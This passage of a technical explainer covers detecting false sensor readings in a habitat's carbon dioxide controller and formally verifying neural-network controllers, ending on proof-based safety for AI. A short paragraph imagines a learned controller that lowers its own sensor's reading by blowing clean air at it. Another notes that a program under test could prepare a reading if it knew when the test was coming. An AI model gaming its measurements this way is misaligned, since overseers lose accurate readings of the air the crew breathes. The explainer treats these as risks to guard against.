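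The improvement over voting comes from using the plant's own behaviour. Suppose a partition splits the cabin into two equal rooms with two people in each, the scrubber is off, and fans exchange air between the rooms. The first room has two sensors and the second has one. Suppose also that each mmHg of difference between the rooms' carbon dioxide levels raises the lower level and reduces the higher one by 0.5 mmHg an hour. If the first room's level rises at 0.7 mmHg an hour, the rate the crew alone would produce, the two levels are equal. If it rises at 1.2, the second room's level must be 1 mmHg higher. Readings over time from any one sensor are therefore enough to determine both levels. Because the plant stays observable after any two sensors are removed, under the theory both levels can be recovered even if one sensor is corrupted, including the only one in the second room. This no longer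 holds if someone shuts the door and stops the fans, because the first room's sensors then can't reveal a false reading in the second.

The theorem assumes that non-faulty sensors are exact, but even the cabin's working sensors have some error. Over an hour, this error could distort the measured rate of rise by 0.6 mmHg an hour, which would put the calculated level in the second room off by about 1.2 mmHg. The first room's sensors still provide evidence about the second room, but only weak evidence.

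Recovering the state is harder than showing that it is recoverable. The ideal method is to find the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the recorded measurements, but this search becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues replace it with an easier calculation that minimises the total size of the corrections instead of their number. This calculation is fast but sometimes tolerates fewer corrupted sensors. Determining how many corrupted sensors a given plant can tolerate also takes a lot of computation, since the obvious method checks up to 2^p combinations for p sensors.

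Detecting corrupted sensors again requires less redundancy than recovering the true state. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) uses the known result that q corrupted sensors are detectable if the plant stays observable after any q sensors are removed. Recovery requires the plant to stay observable after any 2q are removed.

Later work relaxed several of the assumptions. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) deals with ordinary measurement error, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the condition to nonlinear plants. In their survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues describe results for corrupted actuators as well as sensors. They consider the theory well established for analysing a stored record. Methods that update the estimate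 as each reading arrives are still under development, and they cannot yet fully handle noise or nonlinear plants, even if the false part of each reading never changes.

According to the survey, even constant sensor offsets cannot be separated from the true state, however long the record, if every sensor may be offset and part of the state would stay where it is when left alone (mathematically, if A has an eigenvalue of 1). The cabin's level is such a quantity, because it changes only by the crew's known output and the scrubber's known removal. This is why the log from the sensor that read 1.2 mmHg low was so convincing. If only a minority of sensors are offset, the sound ones can still expose the error.

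It may be possible to tolerate more faulty sensors if people need to know only whether the plant is safe. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies safety monitors for mobile-phone networks, where some measurements come from handsets that an attacker may control. In the modelled network, tracking only the quantities that determine safety raised the number of tolerable corrupted channels from one to two or three, depending on how the safety condition was written. Adding instruments that the attacker could not reach helped more, with three trusted counters raising the number from two to six.

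These figures come from a company preprint about one modelled network. Al-Eryani points out that an error of a fraction of a per cent in the model could change the calculated number threefold. More generally, accurate data can still be misleading. For example, a handset can accurately report a bad signal that its owner caused on purpose, and digital signatures do not protect against this.

### Failures that sensors share

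Counting sensors is useful only if they do not all fail together. Suppose that each of three sensors has a probability of 0.01 of failing before the next inspection. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such as humid air or a botched calibration. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each sensor's separate failures have a probability of 0.009. The vote then fails with probability

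0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

This is four times as high, and the shared cause accounts for about 80% of it. Such a shared cause is a *common-cause failure*. Extra sensors of the same kind barely help:

| Arrangement | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Majority of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Majority of five | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

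Making the sensors less alike helps more. If three sensors share only a hundredth of their failures, the figure drops to about 0.0004. Designers can use sensors that work on different physical principles, power them separately, and have different people calibrate them with different equipment. But nobody knows the shared fraction very well, because shared failures are rare. An engineer who puts it at a tenth is mostly relying on judgement and experience with similar equipment.

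The probabilities also don't show how easily each kind of failure can be detected. When two of three sensors fail independently, they usually give different wrong readings, so the voter finds no majority, which at least reveals a fault. But if all three were calibrated with the same mislabelled gas bottle, they would agree on a wrong reading, and the crew would be reassured by the agreement.

### Checks by physical law

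When the carbon dioxide sensors agree on a wrong value, a fact about the plant that does not depend on them can reveal the error. In the cabin, the most useful such fact is conservation of mass. Carbon dioxide that the crew breathe out stays in the air unless something removes it.

Suppose the power meter shows that the scrubber has drawn no power for two hours. The level must have risen by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 mmHg. A sensor that went from reading 0.3 mmHg too high to reading 0.3 mmHg too low could miss at most 0.6 mmHg of that rise, so a flat reading is false, even if three sensors give it. Flat readings for 52 minutes are enough to show that the sensors are wrong, because by then the expected rise exceeds 0.6 mmHg.

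The argument relies on the crew's output, which drops when they sleep, but the flat reading could be correct only if they were producing less than 0.3 mmHg an hour, under half their daily average. The argument also assumes that the power meter and the count of people in the room are correct. The check therefore shows only that the sensor or one of these assumptions is wrong. If the crew can confirm the assumptions by looking around, the sensor is the most likely source of the error.

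When the scrubber is drawing power, a flat reading proves much less. With a new scrubber the level would fall by 0.8 mmHg an hour, but a worn one that removed only 0.7 would hold it steady. The controller in the second of the four cabins did not allow for this. Whether new or worn, the scrubber can never remove more than 1.5 mmHg an hour, so a reading that drops from 4.5 to 2.3 in an hour is false even if the cabin is empty. The only exception is a leak, which would show on the pressure gauge. An intruder might cause such a drop by switching abruptly to yesterday's log.

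The 

calculation missing at Texas City was a check of this kind. In *Issues in Integrated Health Management of Life Support Systems*, Kortenkamp, Biswas and Manders propose coarse models of material and energy balance for the whole habitat and detailed physical models for diagnosing particular machines. They argue that a detailed model of everything would take too long to build and probably too long to run.

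In a sealed cabin, an oxygen sensor could also, in principle, confirm how much carbon dioxide the crew produces, because people use slightly more than one molecule of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide they breathe out. But the partial pressure of oxygen in ordinary air is about 160 mmHg, so a sensor accurate to 1% could be off by 1.6 mmHg, which is more than the crew's breathing would lower the oxygen pressure in two hours.

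### Estimates from a model of the scrubber

Engineers often run such comparisons continuously with a *Kalman filter*, a program that predicts the next value from a model and then shifts the prediction towards the reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

The weight K lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the sensor is precise compared with the model. The standard filter assumes random errors of known size, which makes it good at smoothing noise and bad at coping with a broken sensor. Take a filter that updates hourly with K = 0.5, in a cabin with the scrubber off and a sensor stuck at 2.3 mmHg. If the true level also starts at 2.3, the hours go like this:

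| Hours | True level | Prediction | Reading | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3.35 | 2.3 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.53 | 2.3 | 2.91 |

The estimate never rises above 3.0, however long the scrubber stays off. The *residual*, the gap between prediction and reading, shows the problem from the first hour, when it is already 0.7. An estimator for a safety-critical plant should therefore test its residuals and reject an implausible reading rather than blend it into the estimate.

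Researchers have begun to apply state estimation to machines that remove carbon dioxide. George (2023), in *Deep-Space Habitat Autonomy Supported by Hierarchical Digital Twin Architecture*, used a test rig at the University of Colorado Boulder that passes air through a bed of zeolite, a porous mineral that traps carbon dioxide. The rig's digital twin, a computer model kept up to date with sensor data, used a Kalman filter by Torralba and colleagues to estimate the gas concentration at points along the bed. George calls these points virtual sensors and compares the estimate at the outlet with the measured value there.

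Virtual sensors could show that a bed is filling up before carbon dioxide breaks through at the outlet. They should not count as extra votes, because they all depend on the model and the same real sensors, and a false inlet reading would distort all of them at once. Tracking a working bed well does not show that a filter would detect a false reading.

The University of Colorado Boulder lists conference papers on diagnosing how badly a carbon dioxide removal system is leaking, simulating worn and faulty parts in the removal assembly, and generating anomalous data. Artificial faults are needed because real ones are too rare to test a detector fairly. At Purdue University, researchers use a rig called HARSH to trigger faults in actual hardware and test whether a habitat's software recovers, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Resilient ExtraTerrestrial Habitats Institute at Purdue University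 releases its Impact Report*. Experimenters could use a rig like this to break sensors deliberately and measure how often the software still accepts the sensors' readings, which is the evidence that matters most here.

For now, people do most of this work. George notes that the space station has threshold alarms on board but that specialists on Earth do most of the monitoring.

### Testing a sensor on purpose

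So far the crew have only watched. They can learn more by changing something and checking the response.

The best test of a sensor's accuracy is a gas sample of known concentration. The test can be no more accurate than the concentration on the bottle's label. If the crew feed the sensor gas with 4 mmHg of carbon dioxide, a working sensor reads between 3.7 and 4.3. The offset sensor from the earlier example, which reads 1.2 too low, and a proportional sensor, which reads 70% of the true value, both show 2.8. A second sample, at 8 mmHg, tells them apart, because the offset sensor then reads 6.8 and the proportional one 5.6.

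Breathing on the sensor is a cruder but free test. Exhaled air contains roughly 30 mmHg of carbon dioxide, so the reading should jump. If it does, the sensor is responding and the display is showing live data, but the reading could still be far from the true value.

The crew can also test a sensor by disturbing the plant. With the level at 2.3 mmHg, they might switch the scrubber off for an hour. The true level would rise to 3.0, so a working sensor's reading should rise by 0.7, give or take 0.6. A stuck sensor would show no change. The test reduces the safety margin, so the crew should run it when the level is low and a spare scrubber is available.

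If the crew choose the moment at random and keep it secret, the disturbance also exposes an intruder who is replaying old readings, because those readings won't show a matching rise. The crew must also hide the timing from the program under test, or it could prepare a suitable reading. In a continuous version of this test, called *watermarking*, a monitor adds small secret variations to the commands and looks for their effect in the readings. Al-Eryani notes that the monitor must be able to control an actuator to do this, not just read sensors.

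A handheld instrument with its own battery and display does not depend on the controller, its network or its screen. The crew can also take it to the places where people breathe, which is what NASA wanted after the bad-air episode of 1999. If the handheld is as accurate as the wall sensor and their readings differ by more than 0.6 mmHg in the same spot, one of the two is wrong, and the test gas can show which. Once the handheld has passed that test, the crew can trust it over any number of wall sensors at that spot, provided that nobody calibrated the wall sensors and the handheld from the same faulty bottle of gas.

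### False readings that fit

An intruder who controls both the carbon dioxide sensor and the power meter can run the cabin's one-line model and send out the readings it predicts, which will obey conservation of mass exactly. A surprise disturbance exposes an intruder who replays recorded readings, but this one could calculate the correct response as it happens. As Ballotta and colleagues explain, a perfectly hidden falsification has to match what some possible state would produce in all the sensors, which is hard for someone who controls only a few. Putting instruments on separate networks makes it harder still, and the handheld meter may not be on any network.

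The physical checks also miss slow drift, which happens without any intruder. A sensor that loses 0.05 mmHg a week will read 1.2 mmHg too low after 24 weeks, yet it drifts less than a thousandth of a mmHg over any two hours. Comparison with sound sensors would eventually reveal the drift, but sensors of the same age and make may drift together, and then only a reference gas or a different type of instrument will reveal it. Calibration has to be frequent enough to keep the drift within the error allowance. At this rate, drift alone uses up the 0.3 mmHg allowance in six weeks, so with yearly calibration the stated bound would be false for most of the year. Every calculation here depends on that bound, as do the mathematical proofs that a controller keeps the cabin within its limit.

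A controller may also be able to affect what its sensors measure. If an air supply vent is near the carbon dioxide sensor, a program that learns to lower the reading could direct clean air at the sensor and leave the far end of the cabin stale. The sensor would be accurate and would agree with other sensors on the same wall, so only a measurement elsewhere in the cabin would show the problem.

Finally, the crew may be in danger from something that no sensor measures. Observability covers only the quantities in the model, and the cabin's model has just one. An overheated cable could fill the air with carbon monoxide while three well-calibrated sensors correctly showed carbon dioxide at 2.5 mmHg. Kortenkamp and colleagues noted that continuous sensing of air and water quality was difficult and that reliable figures often required laboratory analysis. For a contaminant that only a laboratory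 can detect, "air normal" at best describes the air when someone last took a sample.

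## What formal verification proves about a controller

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a written specification, such as that carbon dioxide will never exceed 4 mmHg. The proof covers every case the model allows, including cases nobody thought to test, which no run of good readings can do. It does not show that the real cabin behaves like the model, which must be established separately.

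### Models, specifications and invariants

A *model* gives the next state as a function of the current one:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

Here x is the state, u is the controller's command, and d is a disturbance, such as sensor error, that can take any value within stated bounds. The controller is also a function, u = π(y), which turns a reading y into a command. Substituting it into the model gives the *closed loop*, in which the disturbances are the only free inputs.

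A *specification* is a statement about the model that is precise enough to prove or refute. "p(t) ≤ 4 for every t" qualifies, but "the air stays good" is too vague. A specification can also cover a self-report, such as "whenever the display shows 'normal', p ≤ 4". If fixed code shows "normal" only when the reading is 3.7 or less, the proof takes one line, because the sensor's error never exceeds 0.3 and so p ≤ 3.7 + 0.3 = 4.

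Nobody can check p(t) ≤ 4 separately for every future moment. Engineers get round this by finding an *invariant*, a set of states that the controlled plant, once inside, never leaves. In symbols, S is invariant if

x ∈ S implies f(x, u, d) ∈ S

for the command u that the controller gives and every allowed disturbance d. If the plant starts in S, it is still in S after one step, therefore after two, and so on without end. If S also lies inside the safe set, the plant is safe for ever.

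### A proof for the cabin

Suppose the cabin's controller follows a simpler rule than before. It takes a reading every 15 minutes. If the reading is 2.5 mmHg or more, it runs the scrubber until the next check. Otherwise, it leaves the scrubber off. The level rises by 0.175 mmHg in 15 minutes with the scrubber off and falls by 0.2 mmHg with it on.

If the level is at most 2.975 mmHg at one check, it stays at or below 2.975 until the next. There are two cases:

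- **The reading is below 2.5.** The sensor reads at most 0.3 too low, so the true level is below 2.8. The scrubber stays off and the level rises by 0.175, to less than 2.975.
- **The reading is 2.5 or more.** The scrubber runs and the level falls, so it stays at or below 2.975.

The level moves in a straight line between checks, so it can't peak in the middle. The levels up to 2.975 therefore form an invariant, and a cabin that starts in it never exceeds

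2.5 + 0.3 + 0.175 = 2.975 mmHg

This is more than 1 mmHg below the limit, and it holds for ten years as well as for a day.

If the sensor can read up to 1.5 mmHg too low, the bound becomes 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.175 = 4.175, and the guarantee is lost even though the controller is unchanged. The danger is real, because with a steady error of that size the scrubber would not start until the true level reached 4 mmHg.

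The largest sensor error this rule can tolerate is 4 − 2.5 − 0.175 = 1.325 mmHg. The sensor that read 1.2 too low let the level reach 4.2 under the earlier rule, but this rule would keep it below 4. If the sensor drifts by 0.05 mmHg a week on top of its ordinary error of 0.3, the guarantee lasts about 20 weeks before the sensor needs recalibration.

The second case also assumes that the scrubber removes carbon dioxide faster than the crew produce it. If the scrubber is worn out, this assumption is false, and the proof fails whatever threshold is chosen.

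### Barrier certificates

With several quantities in the state, it is often convenient to describe the invariant by a function that is negative inside it, zero on its edge and positive outside. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, u, d)) ≤ 0 for every allowed disturbance.

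The plant starts where B is at most zero and can never reach a place where B is positive, so it never becomes unsafe. In the cabin, B(p) = p − 2.975 works. For a plant that changes continuously, with dx/dt = f(x, u, d), a common form of the third condition is

∇B(x) · f(x, u, d) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

which means that the plant always moves inwards at the edge.

Checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding one, and a certificate that passes the check is valid however it was found. Researchers often train a neural network to propose B and then try to prove that the conditions hold.

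Sensor error makes certificates harder to find. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe a "measurement-robust" certificate, whose condition must hold for every state compatible with the reading. If the error is too large, there may be no function that satisfies it. The cabin controller can err toward running the scrubber, since running it too much does little harm. But if an insulin pump's reading is compatible with both dangerously low and dangerously high blood glucose, no dose is right for both.

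### Reachable sets

When nobody has an invariant to hand, a program can calculate where the plant might go. The *reachable set* R(t) contains every state possible at time t. R(0) is the set of starting states, and

R(t+1) = { f(x, u, d) : x ∈ R(t), d allowed }

The plant is safe up to time T if none of the sets from R(0) to R(T) contains an unsafe state. (The motion between steps needs its own check, unless it is as simple as the cabin's.)

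Suppose the cabin starts somewhere between 2.4 and 2.6 mmHg. Any level in that range could give a reading on either side of 2.5, so the calculation has to follow both commands:

| Minutes | If the scrubber was off | If the scrubber was on | Enclosing interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.575 to 2.775 | 2.2 to 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.775 |
| 30 | 2.375 to 2.95 | 2.0 to 2.575 | 2.0 to 2.95 |
| 45 | 2.175 to 2.975 | 2.0 to 2.75 | 2.0 to 2.975 |
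| 60 | 2.175 to 2.975 | 2.0 to 2.775 | 2.0 to 2.975 |

The interval at 60 minutes contains no new values, so the calculation has produced an invariant by itself and can stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to certify a controller for unlimited time.

At 15 minutes the level can't be between 2.4 and 2.575, but the enclosing interval includes those values. This is *over-approximation*, which means using a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain the real one. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the real one. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the plant may not be able to reach any of them. Kresse and colleagues point out that failing to certify a controller doesn't show that it is unsafe. They also cite a proof that the exact problem is undecidable for sufficiently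 general systems that mix continuous motion with switching, so no algorithm can settle every case.

### Checking a neural network by hand

The cabin's rule has one threshold, and anyone can see what it does. A neural network computes its output from layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function applied after each layer. The most common such function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A network with two ReLU units is small enough to verify on paper:

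y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), for x between 0 and 1

The task is to prove that y is never more than 1. Trying a thousand values of x would support this but not prove it, because there are infinitely many others.

The simplest method carries intervals through the network. If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, and so is 1 − 2x. Each ReLU's output is then between 0 and 1, and their sum is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim.

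The looseness comes from forgetting that both units receive the same x. The first reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0, so they never do so together. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 recovers this information:

- **x from 0 to 0.5.** 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first unit gives 0. The second gives at most 1, so y ≤ 1.
- **x from 0.5 to 1.** 1 − 2x is never positive, so the second unit gives 0. The first gives at most 1, so y ≤ 1.

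The halves cover the whole range, so the claim is proved.

A better kind of bound makes the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Substituting 2x − 1 for z shows that the first unit outputs at most x, and substituting 1 − 2x shows that the second outputs at most 1 − x. Their sum is at most x + (1 − x) = 1. The method works here because both bounds are in terms of x, so the x terms cancel.

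Specialists call this loss of information the *dependency problem*, and its severity can depend on how a formula is written. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example. Let a lie between 0.5 and 1, b between −2 and −1.5, and j between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic on 2a(b + a(j + 0.5)) gives a range from −5 to 0, which proves that the expression is never positive. If the same expression is multiplied out first, the range becomes −5.75 to 1.5, which includes positive values and so no longer proves this.

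### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Verification programs combine the two techniques. The leading one is alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain for control engineers. The user writes the property as F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, meaning a range for each input. To prove that y is below 1.1 in the example, F would be 1.1 − y. The program then works as follows:

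1. It breaks F into elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs.
2. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and combines these into a single linear lower bound, F(x) ≥ a·x + b. This step is *bound propagation*.
3. It finds the lowest value of a·x + b in the box, which always occurs at a corner. If that value is positive, it has proved the property for the whole box.
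4. If not, it splits the problem and repeats the process on each part. This is *branch and bound*. The linear bounds usually become tighter as the parts shrink.

The program returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Alpha and beta are adjustable numbers. Alpha sets the slopes of some of the linear bounds, and beta lets the bounds account for the splits. The program searches for the values that give the tightest bound, which remains valid even if the search finds poor values.

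Splitting can produce an unmanageable number of parts. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million boxes. Li and colleagues say that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once, which helps a great deal in practice but doesn't change how fast the number grows.

### From the network to the plant

Verifying a network in isolation produces an *open-loop* result, which is a fact about its outputs for a given range of inputs. A *closed-loop* result describes how the plant behaves over time under the network's control. An open-loop result can be almost useless as evidence of safety. For example, a proof might show that a braking network brakes fully whenever an obstacle is within 20 metres, but a car going too fast to stop in that distance will still hit the obstacle.

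For a simple plant, the right open-loop fact may be enough. If a neural network replaced the rule in the cabin, a verifier could check that it turns the scrubber on for every reading of 2.5 mmHg or more. The earlier proof used no other fact about the controller, so the bound of 2.975 would hold for the network too. But someone has to find a sufficient fact, and for most plants nobody has. The usual alternative is to calculate reachable sets, passing each one through the network and then the plant, step by step.

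Over-approximation then accumulates. Suppose a verifier doesn't track the connection between the cabin's level and the command, and assumes only that the scrubber is either on or off at each step. If the level starts between 2.4 and 2.6 mmHg, the verifier's upper bound rises by 0.175 mmHg every 15 minutes. It reaches 4.0 mmHg after two hours and passes the limit at the next step, although the true level never exceeds 2.975 mmHg.

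A similar error, the *wrapping effect*, arises when a program stores each reachable set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the plant rotates a square set by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around the result has sides about 1.4 times as long. The next step starts from that larger box. After eight rotations, the real square is back where it began, but the calculated one has sides 16 times as long.

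Lin and colleagues measured the growth on a simulated rover that steers around an obstacle using a neural network. They compared NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that passes sets from step to step, with their own method, which calculates a safety value at each point of a grid. Both tools mapped the starting states from which a collision might occur. NNV's region was 1.86 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second, and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the grid method took less than half a minute on a graphics processor. The grid method's accuracy depends on how fine the grid is, so its region is not an exact reference, but the ratio between the two regions clearly increased with the horizon.

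### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare such tools each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural-network controllers, in which participants applied four tools to 12 benchmarks.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested a new program, CLIPPER, against five others on the benchmarks from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). CLIPPER encloses the plant's equations and the network between linear bounds, so it can apply both bound propagation and branch-and-bound to the whole loop. It can split a state in the middle of a run as well as at the start.

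In four of the 12 test problems the specification turned out to be false, so there was nothing to prove, and the programs could only calculate reachable sets. The results for the other eight were as follows, with CORA as the strongest of the older tools:

| System | State variables | Time covered | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with a rotating arm | 4 | 20 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
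| Car parking at a point | 4 | 10 s | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Robot navigation, standard network | 4 | 6 s | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Robot navigation, robust network | 4 | 6 s | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No proof | No proof |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight, and none of the six programs proved the other two. Progress has still been quick. OVERTVerify, an older program of the same general type, needed four and a half hours for the parking problem.

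The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a problem is to verify. The docking problem has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, yet no tool could verify it. It combines a wide range of starting positions, a larger network than most of the other problems, and a speed limit that depends on distance.

Most of the looseness came from the plant's equations rather than the networks, so CLIPPER never split on a network unit in these tests. The networks are small, typically with one to five layers of 20 to 500 units. In the parking problem, only 7 of the 500 units could switch between zero and positive output within the ranges calculated in the first pass.

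These results have limitations. Akinwande and colleagues ran the competing tools themselves, though they checked the settings against those the tools' makers had used. They also replaced each continuous plant with a version that moves in steps, as the competition's organisers advised, so the proofs don't cover the motion between steps. The longest problem lasts 40 seconds, whereas a habitat has to stay safe for months. This kind of calculation can't cover that long unless the sets stop growing, as they did in the cabin.

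### Controllers designed for proof

Building a controller that can be verified is often easier than verifying one trained without this in mind. Harapanahalli and colleagues train the controller and its certificate together, penalising loose bounds during training. In under ten minutes, they produced a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables and a proof that any two of the quadrotor's paths within a certain region get steadily closer together. They used algebra to reduce the final check from more than 10³⁰ cases to 1,024. This kind of certificate doesn't by itself guarantee that the quadrotor stays in the region, so it can't replace an invariant.

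Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each, so the verifier can use the exact command instead of a bound on it. When a proof fails, their program works backwards from the failure to find an earlier moment at which a different command would have prevented it. The program then changes the command only in the cell for that moment. The researchers used this method to repair controllers for cruise control, docking and a car.

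### When the controller's estimate is wrong

Most of these proofs assume that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues drop this assumption. The controller in their analysis receives x + e, where x is the true state and e is an error of bounded size, and the error behaves like an opponent that always chooses the most harmful value. For each starting state x, the program calculates

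V(x) = the smallest margin of safety at any time, under the worst possible errors

If V(x) is positive, the plant is safe from x.

The main example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, a simple formula sets the steering, and the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. The bounds on the network's errors come from running it on a test set of simulated runway images. The aircraft is provably safe when the bounds cover 99.68% of the observed errors. When they are widened to cover 99.7%, the analysis produces a sequence of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway.

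Widening the error bounds to cover about one more image in 5,000 is therefore enough to turn the guarantee into a failure. Even the successful proof doesn't cover the roughly three images in a thousand whose errors exceed its bounds. A single large error would probably not matter much, since the worst case requires errors that persist in the harmful direction. As in the cabin, the safety guarantee depends on a measured error bound, which is only as good as the test data. The analysis also helped with design by identifying different steering settings that remain safe with the wider bounds.

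In another example, a rover drives in the dark, and the error in its position estimate grows until it turns on its headlights. The analysis gives the longest time the rover can safely drive without them, much as the cabin's proof gave an interval between calibrations.

Lin and colleagues also tried random simulation on the rover, with 10,000 runs from each starting point. The simulation missed many unsafe starting points that the analysis found, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

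### The vancomycin study

The work closest to life support is on dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose a dose every 12 hours and proved that, in their model, the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit, however long the treatment lasts.

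The problem resembles the cabin's. A single quantity has to stay under a limit, it changes slowly, and the controller acts at fixed intervals. In the model, the concentration from one dose D after time t is

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

The constants kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume the drug spreads through. The concentration rises to a peak and then declines. The peak is proportional to the dose D, so it equals kD, where k depends only on the patient's constants.

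Sirman and colleagues divided the proof between two programs. Marabou, a neural-network verifier, checked an open-loop fact. For every concentration c up to the limit L, the network's dose f(c) satisfies

c + k f(c) ≤ L

The network never prescribes a dose that, at its peak, would add more than the gap between the patient's current level and the limit. If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 14, the dose may add at most 6. The network has five inputs (concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and this property is simple enough for Marabou to verify.

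The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of doses, and is written in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so when the next dose is due, all the earlier ones are already declining. Their total can only fall from its current value c, and the new dose adds at most L − c. The sum therefore stays within L, and the same reasoning applies at the next dose. As with the cabin, an invariant gives a guarantee with no time limit, which would be hard to get from a step-by-step calculation of reachable sets.

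The researchers demonstrate a method and don't claim to have produced a usable treatment. They trained the network on data from 50 simulated patients and didn't evaluate how well it doses. The specification rules out only overdoses, so a network that always prescribed a trace of the drug would satisfy it. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections.

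In the proof, the controller receives the exact concentration that the model calculates. If a blood test read too low, the provable maximum would rise by the size of the error. Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result.

The theorem itself also has a gap. It allows for some of the drug already being in the patient's blood at the start, but its formula for the total counts only the doses the controller has given. Suppose the limit is 20 and the patient starts at 18. The first dose may add 2. If half of everything has gone by the time of the second dose, the true level is about 10, but the formula counts only about 1. It would then permit a dose that adds 19, taking the patient to about 29. The repair looks easy. The formula can include the drug present at the start, and the same induction works because that drug only declines. But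 Rocq could not have caught the omission, because a proof checker establishes only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. People still have to check whether the definitions describe the intended situation.

### What remains out of reach

Existing methods can verify even a neural-network controller for a single slow quantity with a known limit, such as the level in the cabin. A whole habitat is much harder because its state includes several gases in every room, humidity, temperatures, water, stored power and the condition of each machine. A grid with 100 points for each quantity has a million points for three quantities and 10²⁴ for twelve. Methods that pass sets of states from one step to the next avoid the grid, but the quadrotor example shows that they can also fail with twelve quantities. Engineers can sometimes divide a habitat into parts and prove each one separately, if they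 can bound how the parts affect one another.

Cameras are another obstacle because nobody has a formula for every image a camera might produce. Researchers use a substitute, such as the measured error bounds in the taxiing example. In an emergency-braking problem studied by Akinwande and colleagues, a second neural network generates images from the distance to the obstacle, so any proof applies only to those generated images. Earlier work on the problem divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and did not determine whether 3,868 of them were safe. One way to prove such a cell safe without analyzing either network is to show that the car would stop in time even with the weakest braking the controller could command.

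Language-model agents are even further from being verified, and none of the work described here attempts to verify one as a controller. The mathematics applies in principle, because transformers, the type of network behind language models, can be broken into elementary operations like any other network, as Li and colleagues note. Size is an obvious difficulty, since the networks in the closed-loop proofs above have hundreds of units, while a large language model has billions of weights.

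A faster computer would not solve the other difficulties. The vancomycin network takes five numbers, each with a known range, so "every possible input" has a clear meaning. An agent reads logs and messages, and nobody has a useful mathematical description of every maintenance log it might see. It also reads its own earlier output, so the state of the system includes a growing text as well as the air. The model of the closed loop would have to include the software tools that the agent's commands pass through. And "the report is truthful" is hard to specify for free prose, although it was easy for a one-word display.

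Engineers can still prove properties of the fixed code between such an agent and the plant. If ordinary software runs the scrubber after every reading of 2.5 mmHg or more, whatever the agent orders, then the level in the cabin stays at or below 2.975 mmHg. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's message that the air is normal.

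## From a proof about a model to safety in the real world

Some researchers want people to rely on proofs in this way, without having to trust the AI itself, even for systems far more capable than people.

### The argument for guaranteed safety

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something impossible. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but cheap and reliable hardware can check one. People could therefore require a proof of safety with every program or action an AI proposes, and reject any that came without one, so they would not need to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

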